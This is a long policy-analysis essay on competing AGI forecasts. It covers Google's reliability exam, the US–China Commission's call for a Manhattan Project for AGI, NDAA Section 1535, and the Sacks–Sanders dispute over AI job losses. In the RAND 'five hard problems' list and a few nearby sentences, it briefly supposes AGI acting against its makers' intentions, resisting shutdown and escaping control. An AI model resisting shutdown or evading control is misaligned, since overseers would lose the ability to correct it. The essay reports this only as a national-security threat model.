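The claim is weaker if human reasoning includes getting easy things right every time. Researchers at Google tested this in November, using 544 questions they wrote that most people can answer without expertise (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

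They chose the questions to embarrass AI. Each one grew out of a "seed" question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers had to agree that failing it would look absurd for such a capable system. They then arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The results depend heavily on how one counts:

| How Kelly and colleagues scored the five best models | Result |
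| --- | --- |
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Correct every time, across repeated tries and close variants | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes fall at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. But the lower figure is what matters to someone who wants to leave a task to AI without checking it, because an assistant who misreads one simple form in thirty is a problem even if the rest of the work is excellent.

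It is harder to say whether 85.8% is below human level. People get bored and make mistakes, so they wouldn't score 100% either, and a large minority may still fail a question that "most people" can answer. Settling this would require testing people under the same rule, with repeated tries and close variants. The exam also concentrates on models' known weak spots, so they would fail less often on easy questions picked at random. But Google seems to expect that there are more weak spots to find. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), the company is offering $50,000 in prizes in a public contest to find other simple tasks that the best models fail.

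The kind of mistake models make matters more for von der Leyen's forecast than the number of mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which suggests that models often fail to see what is in the picture and that more thinking can't make up for it. Most people would call counting steaming mugs looking rather than reasoning, so the exam is weak evidence against a forecast about reasoning. It does count against the Action Plan's "matching human capabilities", because seeing is one of those capabilities. The exam also can't show that models meet that broader description, since every question is a single exchange and none requires them to carry a project through.

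The word "AI" is also ambiguous. The figures above are for the five best models, but Kelly and colleagues also tested smaller, faster ones, the kind companies often use because they are cheap. Among twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of question groups that a model got right every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. 2026 was a good guess if von der Leyen was forecasting what the best laboratories could build. If she meant the AI that a citizen is likely to meet on a company's website, the accuracy of her forecast depends a great deal on which model the company uses.

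In February 2026 Lord Ranger, a Conservative peer, told Britain's House of Lords that most experts predict AGI between 2040 and 2045, if it comes at all, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026). That is close to the forecast that von der Leyen had called out of date nine months earlier. But he equated AGI with "the singularity", which usually means the point at which machines improve themselves too fast for people to follow or predict the results. His date doesn't contradict hers, because AI could approach human reasoning in 2026 and still not reach that point until the 2040s.

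## The US–China Commission and the Pentagon: AI as a military advantage

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) cared more about which country would have AGI first than about when it would arrive. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on what economic ties with China mean for national security. All twelve members voted for its *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024. Their first of 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI.

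### What the commission asked for

The commissioners wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. A chipmaker would have to fill DX-rated orders before commercial orders and most other military ones.

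The commission didn't say how much its proposed AI initiative should cost. Tong's Reuters article, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that they had more or less left the contracts to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry.

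But success in those programmes was easy to recognise, because the bomb had to explode and the astronauts had to land on the moon. An official who signs a contract for AGI also needs a way to tell whether the company has delivered it, and the commissioners offered only a definition. They wrote that AGI generally means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

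The journalist Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, pointed out that this definition contains two thresholds, one for matching people and one for surpassing the smartest of them. The definition still works if one ignores the first, since a machine that beats the best human at everything is also at least as good as everyone else. Read this way, AGI is roughly what Bostrom calls superintelligence, but stricter in one way, because he required superiority only in "practically every field". If one living comedian wrote better jokes than a system, it would not count as AGI, even if it designed better submarines than any engineer and planned better campaigns than any general.

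It also isn't how people generally define AGI. METR's definition requires expert-level work in the great majority of non-physical jobs, and Buchanan's requires the ability to do almost any cognitive task. The two halves of the commission's definition could cause trouble in practice, because a programme manager could quote the first to announce success or the second to seek another five years of funding.

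### The evidence for a race

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the report, gives findings on AI that are mostly reassuring for Americans. The United States led in models and total computing power, and together with like-minded countries it had the advantage in advanced chips. Each side had some advantages in data. China was advancing quickly but having "mixed success". The chapter describes the two countries as "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies as a whole, including batteries and electric vehicles, where China was clearly ahead.

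These findings don't rule out a race, since a leading country can be overtaken, but they aren't evidence that China was trying to build AGI. Lovely looked for such evidence in the nearly 800-page report and found none. AGI came up only a handful of times, always where the commissioners recommended that the United States build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

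Lovely also looked at the Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI, which people often cite as proof of its ambitions. The plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its target for the AI industry was 1 trillion yuan, which he thought looked like ordinary industrial growth and nothing like the effects people expect from AGI. He found technical mistakes in the commission's report as well, such as a description of OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". Such mistakes make it less likely that anyone with technical knowledge checked the definition, though they don't refute the recommendation.

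Later testimony supports Lovely's view of the Chinese government. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to make use of AI. Chinese companies may want AGI, though. Jim Mitre of RAND told senators in 2025 that leading labs in both countries were in "hot pursuit" of it. Chan and Mitre could both be right, and a government that mainly wants better factories might still end up with AGI if one of its companies builds it.

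Kuiken's own argument doesn't depend on what China intends. He told Axios that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and that they shouldn't count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This is a sensible precaution, since a government that waits for proof may get it too late. But no evidence could count against his argument. Finding a Chinese AGI project would be a reason to race, and finding nothing would leave the argument as strong as before. Lovely compares the situation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, when the United States had dozens.

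Two months after the commission reported, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Kuiken could reasonably take this as proof that he was right about surprises. But it also complicates the case for his programme. If Chinese companies can stay within months of American ones, the United States might reach AGI only months before China, and the value of getting there first would depend on what a country can do in those months.

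Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. He said there were "definitely risks along the way", and that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese one. That preference doesn't address the possibility that neither government could control it.

### From AGI to a decisive advantage

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that a rival state cannot resist or catch up. Whether a country has one depends partly on its rival, so testing the country's AI is not enough to establish it. A hacking system that could cripple a state with neglected computer networks might achieve little against a state that had just repaired them.

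For AGI to give a country a decisive advantage, all of the following would have to happen:

1. The country gets AGI before its rival.
2. It turns AGI into something that matters in a conflict, such as a weapon, a defence or much faster arms production.
3. The rival has no adequate defence, and no way to retaliate that would deter an attack.
4. The rival can't build, buy or steal an equivalent in time.
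5. The leading country uses its lead, or credibly threatens to, before the lead disappears.

The original Manhattan Project didn't achieve everything on this list. The United States built the first working bomb, and for four years no other country had one. But the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, with help from spies, and China followed in 1964, which the commission's chapter mentions as a success of state-led research. The United States never used its monopoly to stop either of them.

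Mitre set out a wider range of dangers in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 25 March 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper of the same name that he had written with his RAND colleague Joel Predd a month earlier. The five problems are:

- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive weapon. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the enemy unable to strike back in the same way.
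- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the balance of power more broadly, for instance by making forces easier to find than to hide, or large numbers of weapons more useful than precise ones.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might coach amateurs through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
- **Artificial entities.** AGI might act independently, against the intentions of the people who built it, and resist being turned off.
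- **Instability.** The race for AGI might itself start a war.

The commission's proposal makes most sense if the main danger is a wonder weapon, because then being first matters enormously. If the danger is a systemic shift, Mitre thinks being first matters less, because historically adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it. Buchanan made the same point with his example of the tank. Winning the race also does little to protect against amateurs with weapons or machines that escape control, and hurrying could make both more likely.

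Great skill in one field could be enough to produce a wonder weapon without AGI, as with the cyber operations that Buchanan discussed. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a lab could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones, "at the touch of a button". Their number would make them dangerous, but they wouldn't be AGI by the commission's definition, because they would cover only one profession and none would have to be better than the best human.

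AGI might also fail to produce a decisive advantage. Suppose an American company finishes AGI in January and a Chinese company finishes its own in July. If the Pentagon needs a year to test the system, train people to use it and connect it to military networks, both countries will have AGI before it changes much for the American forces. China might even gain the advantage if its military is quicker to put AGI to use.

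Recursive self-improvement could change this. If the American system spent those six months designing better versions of itself, it might be far ahead of its rival by July. A lot therefore depends on whether a lead grows faster than a competitor can copy it. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines the economic version of this problem and distinguishes temporary gains from self-reinforcing advantages. It argues that AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that would let a leader turn an early lead into lasting dominance. The commissioners treated a very similar possibility as a reason for a national programme.

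Other researchers at RAND (2026) now describe five related races instead of one. Their July paper calls these a "pentathlon", in which developing AGI is separate from gaining military power from AI and from adopting AI across the economy. The commission has moved in a similar direction. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March paper by its researchers, argues that China's manufacturing and its open AI models, which anyone can download, strengthen each other. Cheap models let factories, logistics networks and robots use AI widely without AGI.

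The commission's annual reports also seem to have changed their emphasis. The 2025 report called for a large effort on quantum technology as well as AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The two technology chapters in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover data and China's attempt to control everything from chips to finished models. AGI isn't in any chapter title, though titles alone are weak evidence of what the commissioners now think.

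False beliefs about a decisive advantage can be dangerous too. Mitre warned that countries will act on the capabilities they think a rival has, as well as on the real ones. If leaders in Beijing believed the United States was months away from permanent dominance, they might think bombing its data centres was safer than waiting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, regard an all-out race driven by this belief as a serious danger to the United States itself. They borrow from Cold War nuclear strategy and propose making the AI industry more resilient, which should make rivals less tempted to attack it.

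Americans can reason the same way about China. A December commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) described proposals ranging from an AGI Manhattan Project to military pre-emption aimed at stopping every country from building AGI. In RAND's exercises about an AGI crisis, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. When an official American body publicly recommends "racing" to AGI, it makes belief in a first-mover advantage more common in both countries.

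### From Rounds's bill to Section 1535

What Congress did next was far smaller than a Manhattan Project. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, chaired the subcommittee that heard Mitre's testimony. On 31 July 2025, Rounds (2025), in *S. 2604*, proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee of senior Pentagon leaders. A version of the idea went into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. It became law on 18 December 2025 as U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), but with a new name and many changes:

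| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Policy | No such duty | A policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI |
| Technology | The "current trajectory" of technologies that "would support" AGI | The "forecasted trajectory", over several time horizons, of technologies that "could enable" AGI |
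| Adversaries | Their progress "towards the goal" of AGI | Their possible uses of AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI |
| Military effects | Applications and implications of AGI | Effects of putting "advanced or general purpose" AI into Pentagon networks |
| Adoption | A strategy for AGI, including guardrails, partnerships and new kinds of funding such as loans | A strategy for "advanced or general purpose" AI, including ways for people to keep making decisions and to override the AI |
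| Threats | Adversaries' use of AGI | Adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Terms defined | AGI; innovation ecosystem | Artificial intelligence; innovation ecosystem |

Both texts make the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian (the deputy secretary) and the country's second-ranking military officer co-chairs of the committee. Under both, the report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, with a public unclassified part, and the committee ends on 31 December 2027.

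Rounds wrote as if AGI was on its way and America's adversaries were trying to build it. Section 1535 leaves both questions open, so its committee could conclude that China isn't pursuing AGI, as Chan believes. Congress also dropped the loans and purchase commitments, the part of the bill closest to what the commission had wanted.

It also lost the definition. Rounds had defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", and distinguished them from narrow systems built for specific tasks. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) quotes the same words from an earlier version of the NDAA. This threshold is far lower than the commission's, because a system needs only the potential to match human intelligence on most cognitive tasks, while the commission's AGI has to beat the sharpest human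 minds at every task.

The enacted text uses "artificial general intelligence" four times but never defines it. Congress borrowed its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the defence act for fiscal year 2019. That definition covers almost any software that learns from data, so it doesn't help distinguish AGI from other software.

Explanations of the provision dealt with the lack of a definition in different ways. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed people at any task. Kraus wrote that people commonly understand AGI as AI that could automate most of the job functions that now require human thinking. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a summary for members of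 Congress, does not mention AGI in its sentence on Section 1535.

### Forecasting without a definition

The committee has to analyse how several technologies might lead to AGI, including today's best models, AI agents, "world models" that predict how their surroundings will change, computer chips modelled on the brain, and ideas from cognitive science. Judging whether a brain-like chip could enable AGI is hard without knowing what AGI must be able to do.

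Suppose the committee's staff predict that by 2029, AI will do three-quarters of all cognitive tasks as well as a typical officer, but none of them better than the best officer. AGI will then exist by 2029 under Rounds's definition, but not under the commission's, by which it might still be decades away. The staff could report either conclusion from the same forecast, and a member of Congress might vote for a very different budget depending on which conclusion the report gave.

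The phrase "more advanced than any existing" systems has a similar problem, because the law doesn't set a date for the comparison. If that date is December 2025, when the act passed, models released in 2026 such as Claude Mythos could qualify, and the Pentagon would need a policy for them now. If the date moves forward with time, the policy will only ever cover systems that don't exist yet.

Whether China is "pursuing" AGI depends on what counts as pursuing it. An analyst could say yes because a Chinese company says it wants to build AGI, or no because there is no government programme to build it.

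There are reasonable arguments for leaving AGI undefined in a law. Congress can't easily update a definition, and AI changes every few months. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, make a similar allowance for Section 1533, which requires the Pentagon to assess its AI models but sets no performance standards. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold for AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", which suggests that a definition might look more precise than it is. Most of the committee's duties also cover advanced AI regardless of what it is called. "General purpose" AI, for example, would normally include the chatbots that the Pentagon began giving its staff in December 2025, so the committee doesn't have to wait for AGI to study how such systems affect commanders.

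These arguments work well for the policy parts of Section 1535 but less well for the forecast, which Congress can't use unless it knows what the committee is forecasting. The committee could solve this itself by choosing a definition of AGI and putting it on the first page of its report.

### What has happened to the committee

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by 30 June that it had done so, or that the committee had met. They don't regard this as proof of neglect, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings. But three months after the deadline, outsiders couldn't tell whether the committee existed or what it thought about AGI.

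In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the plans for the committee, and suggested that it focus on competition with China.

Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could be valuable because the Pentagon might otherwise put off planning for AGI. They also think it could fail, partly because Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon and may hand the work to subordinates, who would write a report that satisfies the law and leave the difficult disagreements for later. If the committee meets only as often as the law requires, it might meet three or four times before the report is due. After that, it would have eleven months left with no set task, and Basumallik and colleagues hope Congress will press it to use that time.

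Section 1535 asks for a "risk-informed" strategy, and the department's leaders have already taken a position on risk. In January 2026 Hegseth released an AI strategy stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what its makers intend. Kraus notes that the strategy also called for weighing risks "as if we were at war". The deputy secretary who co-chairs the committee works for Hegseth, so the report is unlikely to recommend much delay.

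The 2027 defence bill doesn't appear to settle what AGI means. As of July, according to Basumallik and colleagues, the House and Senate versions covered autonomous weapons, AI procurement, adversaries' capabilities, AI incident reporting and large-scale use of AI agents. Basumallik and colleagues mention no definition of AGI and no change to the committee. In the House, Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed a review of catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's own use of "advanced artificial intelligence", another term with no obvious boundary. The final text could differ from all of these.

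In November, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the executive branch's switch to "super intelligence" also affects the Pentagon. The January report may therefore be about something that is not mentioned in the law requiring it.

### The six questions

1. What must the system be able to do? For the commission, everything, and better than anyone. Yet the military advantage it wanted might need only one skill, such as hacking. Section 1535 has no threshold for AGI, so its committee can pick one.
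2. Which people is it measured against? The commission chose the sharpest human minds. In practice, though, both documents are more concerned with a comparison between countries. An American system that fell short of every human expert could still be worth a great deal to the Pentagon if China's were worse.
3. Which stage does the claim concern? The commission wanted to acquire a capability, and its recommendation has little to do with how the armed forces would use it. Section 1535 covers all three stages, from the technologies that might lead to AGI to their effects on military command.
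4. By what date? The commission gave none, so its claim can't fail by a deadline. A race implies that the finish is close enough to be worth running for, but multi-year contracts would suit a finish in 2028 or in 2040. Section 1535 asks for forecasts over "multiple time horizons" and leaves their length to the committee. The only dates in it are administrative.
5. With what probability? Neither document has one. Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which says nothing about the chance of arriving. Congress used "could" and "possible" in Section 1535 and didn't ask for probabilities, though the committee is free to supply them.
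6. On whose evidence? The commissioners held six hearings in 2024 with 59 witnesses, one of them on emerging technologies, and also received classified briefings. Some of what they learned may be in a classified annex that Lovely couldn't read, so they may have had better evidence about China than they published. Section 1535's committee can draw on the intelligence agencies and on the companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. The public part of its report should show how much it relied on either.

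## David Sacks and Bernie Sanders: AI that replaces workers

In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote that people were exaggerating the danger of mass job loss. Two months later the staff of Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, estimated that AI and other automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years.

Both were responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The unemployment prediction is easy to check against the rate the government publishes every month, but the jobs prediction is harder to check because official statistics have no category for entry-level jobs. The word "could" also doesn't specify how likely these outcomes are.

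The American labour force is about 170 million people, and unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. Unemployment at even the bottom of Amodei's range would mean about ten million more people out of work.

### What Sacks denied

Sacks posted his reply on X on 9 August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, using a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in disaster. The economics blog that reproduced the post, in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), agreed with him. He rejected three predictions:

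- One company's model would improve itself so fast that no competitor could catch up (a "rapid take-off").
- That model would quickly become a "godlike superintelligence".
- AI would destroy jobs on an "apocalyptic" scale.

He answered the first two by pointing to competition. Five major American companies were building models with similar test scores, and they kept overtaking one another. Free, open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He answered the third by arguing that AI still needed people to give it context, prompt it heavily, check its output and repeat the process, and that models were "still at zero" in setting their own goals.

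The competition was good evidence that no take-off had happened yet, but much weaker evidence that one wouldn't happen later, since the companies might look just as evenly matched a month before it. Sacks allowed for this when he wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

Competition is also weak evidence of whether AGI is near, because five companies could all build AGI within a few months of each other and still have similar test scores. Sacks quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between many systems "rather than a single dominant AGI". So Sacks mostly denied that AGI would arrive suddenly and belong to one company. He also called AGI "overhyped", meaning that people expect too much of it or expect it too soon, but he didn't say it was impossible or give a later date.

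Competition doesn't protect jobs either. If five companies sell software that can do a bookkeeper's work, the price will fall and more employers will buy it. Only the argument about prompting and checking bears on employment. Sacks had made it more clearly in June 2025, when he answered Amodei directly. He said it is "very hard to replace a human job entirely" and easier to replace pieces of it (Struyk, *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*).

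AI agents can now do a day's worth of programming with few instructions, so that argument's point about heavy prompting is weaker than it was. Its point about checking holds up better, because even the best models still occasionally get simple questions wrong, as the Google exam showed.

Sacks's view of job loss hardened, and by December 2025 he was calling it a "hoax", according to Benzinga's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Debunks AI-Linked Job Losses* (2025). He cited figures from the investment company Vanguard showing that the occupations most exposed to AI were doing better than the rest of the labour market. By June 2026 he had left his post as AI czar. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, quotes him as writing that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had "begun to walk back their claims of massive job loss", but too late to repair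 public trust. He told CBS News in an interview around September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). CBS News still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

He doesn't think AI is weak, though. In the June post he warned that an AI under government control could "curate reality" and watch Americans on a mass scale. Like the surveillance that worried Buchanan, this wouldn't require AGI.

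### Nearly 100 million jobs

Sanders leads the minority on the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, published on 6 October 2025, represents the views of the committee's minority staff, not the whole committee. It estimates that AI could replace 97 million jobs, more than half of all jobs in the country, including those of 89% of fast-food and counter workers, 64% of accountants, 47% of truck drivers and 40% of registered nurses.

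This is a much broader claim than Amodei's, which was about entry-level office workers. The staff counted the effects of robots and self-driving vehicles as well as chatbots, and called them all "artificial labor". The staff's claim is still well short of the full automation of labour that Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about.

The staff produced the number in five steps:

1. They took a government database called O*NET, which breaks occupations down into tasks. It gave them 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations.
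2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate each task. The choices were that within ten years automation could not do it, could do it with a person involved, could do part of it, or could do all of it.
3. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplementary ones.
4. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced.
5. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

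The second step relies on a chatbot's guesses about technology ten years ahead. GPT-4.1 was trained on a great deal of text about work, but that text included no special information about 2035. The staff don't describe checking its ratings against anyone else's.

The fourth step is a bigger problem, because the staff don't give the formula and it is hard to see what formula could work for every occupation. Suppose AI takes over a truck driver's paperwork and route planning but can't drive. The company still needs one driver per truck, so few drivers lose their jobs, even if AI does many of their tasks. If AI can also drive, the company may need hardly any drivers. A 47% loss of jobs would need another explanation, such as trucks that drive themselves on motorways but not in cities.

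The total also leaves out any jobs that automation creates. The consultancy McKinsey tried to include them in *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that about 11 million American workers, with a range of 6 to 16 million, may have to move out of declining occupations over the next decade. McKinsey thinks the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. Sanders's staff had supported their case with a 2023 McKinsey estimate that AI and related technologies could automate activities taking up 60–70% of employees' time. The two estimates are compatible because the earlier one measures the work that machines could do, not the number of people who would have to find different work.

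The staff acknowledged much of this, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that their analysis had all the limitations of ChatGPT, and that it described "one potential future" in which companies push automation aggressively. Sanders was less cautious, saying "I am afraid it may be an underestimate," as quoted in Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025).

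The staff also used Sacks's words against him, quoting his statements to Fox News in May 2025 that "the robots are coming" and that a humanoid robot could in theory do "anything that a human can physically do". These statements are awkward for his view that AI will replace only pieces of jobs, and they are another sign that he did not object in principle to very general machines.

Each man's forecast suited what he already wanted from government. Sacks wanted fewer state laws on AI. In January 2026 he warned of a "fit of pessimism" and gave Sanders's call to halt data-centre construction as an example (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). Sanders's staff proposed a tax on robots, but also a 32-hour week, stronger unions and a ban on companies buying back their own shares. The case for most of these doesn't depend on 97 million jobs disappearing,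 and the staff justified them partly by pointing to decades of stagnant wages.

One of their smaller proposals was for companies to report when layoffs are due to automation. These reports would help settle the argument because they would be better evidence than a chatbot's ratings, though they would miss people whom companies never hired.

### From tasks to jobs

An invented insurer with 100 claims clerks shows how far apart the different numbers can be.

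AI could do 60% of the clerks' work. The insurer uses it for only 25%, because the other 35% involves old software, cautious regulators or upset customers. Checking the AI's work takes time equal to 5% of the original workload, so the net saving is 20%, and 80 clerks could handle the claims that used to take 100. But lower costs allow the insurer to cut its prices and attract 10% more business, so it needs 88 clerks.

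| Question | Number of clerks |
| --- | --- |
| How many clerks' work could AI do? | 60 |
| How many clerks' work does the insurer give it? | 25 |
| How many clerks' time does it save, after checking? | 20 |
| How many jobs disappear, after the business grows? | 12 |
| How many clerks does the insurer lay off, if 12 were leaving anyway? | 0 |

A newspaper could accurately report that AI can do 60% of claims work, or that the insurer has laid off nobody because of AI, but a school-leaver would not learn from either headline that 12 jobs had gone. The industry might lose more than 12% of its jobs, because some of the insurer's new customers probably came from rivals, which now need fewer clerks.

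Sanders's staff quoted a real example of the same arithmetic. JPMorgan Chase told investors that it expected to employ about 10% fewer people in operations over five years while the business grew by more than 25%, which meant a productivity gain of over 40%. Without that growth, a 40% gain would let the bank do the same work with about 29% fewer people, so growth would save nearly two-thirds of the jobs that AI made unnecessary.

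Amodei has made a version of this argument himself. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10%", and that this part grows to fill people's time (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why*). He was relying on the Jevons paradox, the idea that making something cheaper can increase its total use. But if each worker produces ten times as much, everyone keeps their job only if customers want about ten times as much. Customers could conceivably want that much more software, but it is hard to imagine them wanting ten times as many tax returns.

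The argument also fails when AI can do the whole job, because there is no 10% left for people to do. AGI, by Buchanan's definition, could do almost every cognitive task in almost every office job. People would keep those jobs only if they were cheaper than the AI, if employers were slow to change, or if customers preferred a human. Sacks's remark that AI replaces pieces of jobs is a good description of AI that falls short of AGI, but it isn't a reason to think that AGI would replace only pieces.

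### The evidence in late 2026

The largest recent estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005–19 had continued, a shortfall of about 4.5%, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from workers "not being hired in the first place" rather than from layoffs.

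This fits the direction of Amodei's and Sanders's forecasts, but AI is only a possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic. Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026) dates the decline from late 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and few companies could have reorganised work around it by the end of the year. AI probably didn't start the decline, though it may help explain why hiring hasn't recovered.

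The evidence on young workers is more specific to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that employment among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Amodei seems to have been right about who would be affected first, but the effects so far are much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level jobs.

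Sacks can point to the unemployment figures and to Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He found no occupation in O*NET in which Claude handles every task, and he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Anthropic was considering going public at the time, which gave it a reason to sound reassuring. The unemployment rate can also understate the problem, because a law graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed.

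AI may be affecting pay more than the number of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations before and after 2023. In the occupations where people used AI most, it found no detectable change in employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth. The decline was larger for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect on top earners. If this is right, job counts won't show the main harm so far, and Sanders's older complaint about who gets the gains from technology looks stronger than his staff's forecast. But Edlich and Slok, like McCrory, measured AI use with Anthropic's data, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

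Official productivity figures provide little evidence that AI has already transformed work. Output per hour in American businesses has lately been growing by roughly 2% a year. That is close to the long-run rate, since Sanders's staff had noted that productivity rose by 150% between 1973 and 2025, or about 1.8% a year. If employers replaced 97 million of roughly 150 million workers over ten years and produced no more than before, output per worker would grow by about 11% a year. The replacement could still come late in the decade. But slow productivity growth is also a problem for Sacks, because workers who use AI well should be producing more.

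None of this settles Amodei's forecast, which runs until May 2030. In June 2026 he became more pessimistic again, saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In September Anthropic set out three levels of disruption for the American job market. The headline of *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) gives a period of four years for a loss on that scale. That figure covers white-collar jobs in general, so it can't be compared directly with Amodei's original figure of half of entry-level ones.

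### The six questions

1. What must the system be able to do, or to cause? For Sanders, replace 97 million jobs, whether or not anyone calls the technology AGI. (He has since proposed a ban on superintelligence, which is a separate claim.) Sacks set no threshold, but unemployment of 20% would clearly prove him wrong about jobs, and one company's model leaving all the others far behind would prove him wrong about take-off.
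2. Which people is it measured against? The workers who do the job now. AI doesn't have to match the best accountant to replace an average one, and an employer may accept worse work if it is cheap enough. Sacks preferred another comparison, between workers who use AI well and workers who don't. He thought the second group would lose their jobs to the first.
3. Which stage does the claim concern? Sanders's headline is about transformation, but his staff worked it out from a forecast of capability and mostly skipped deployment. Sacks argued from what models could do in 2025 to what they would do to employment.
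4. By what date? About October 2035 for Sanders. Sacks gave none, and described the situation "right now".
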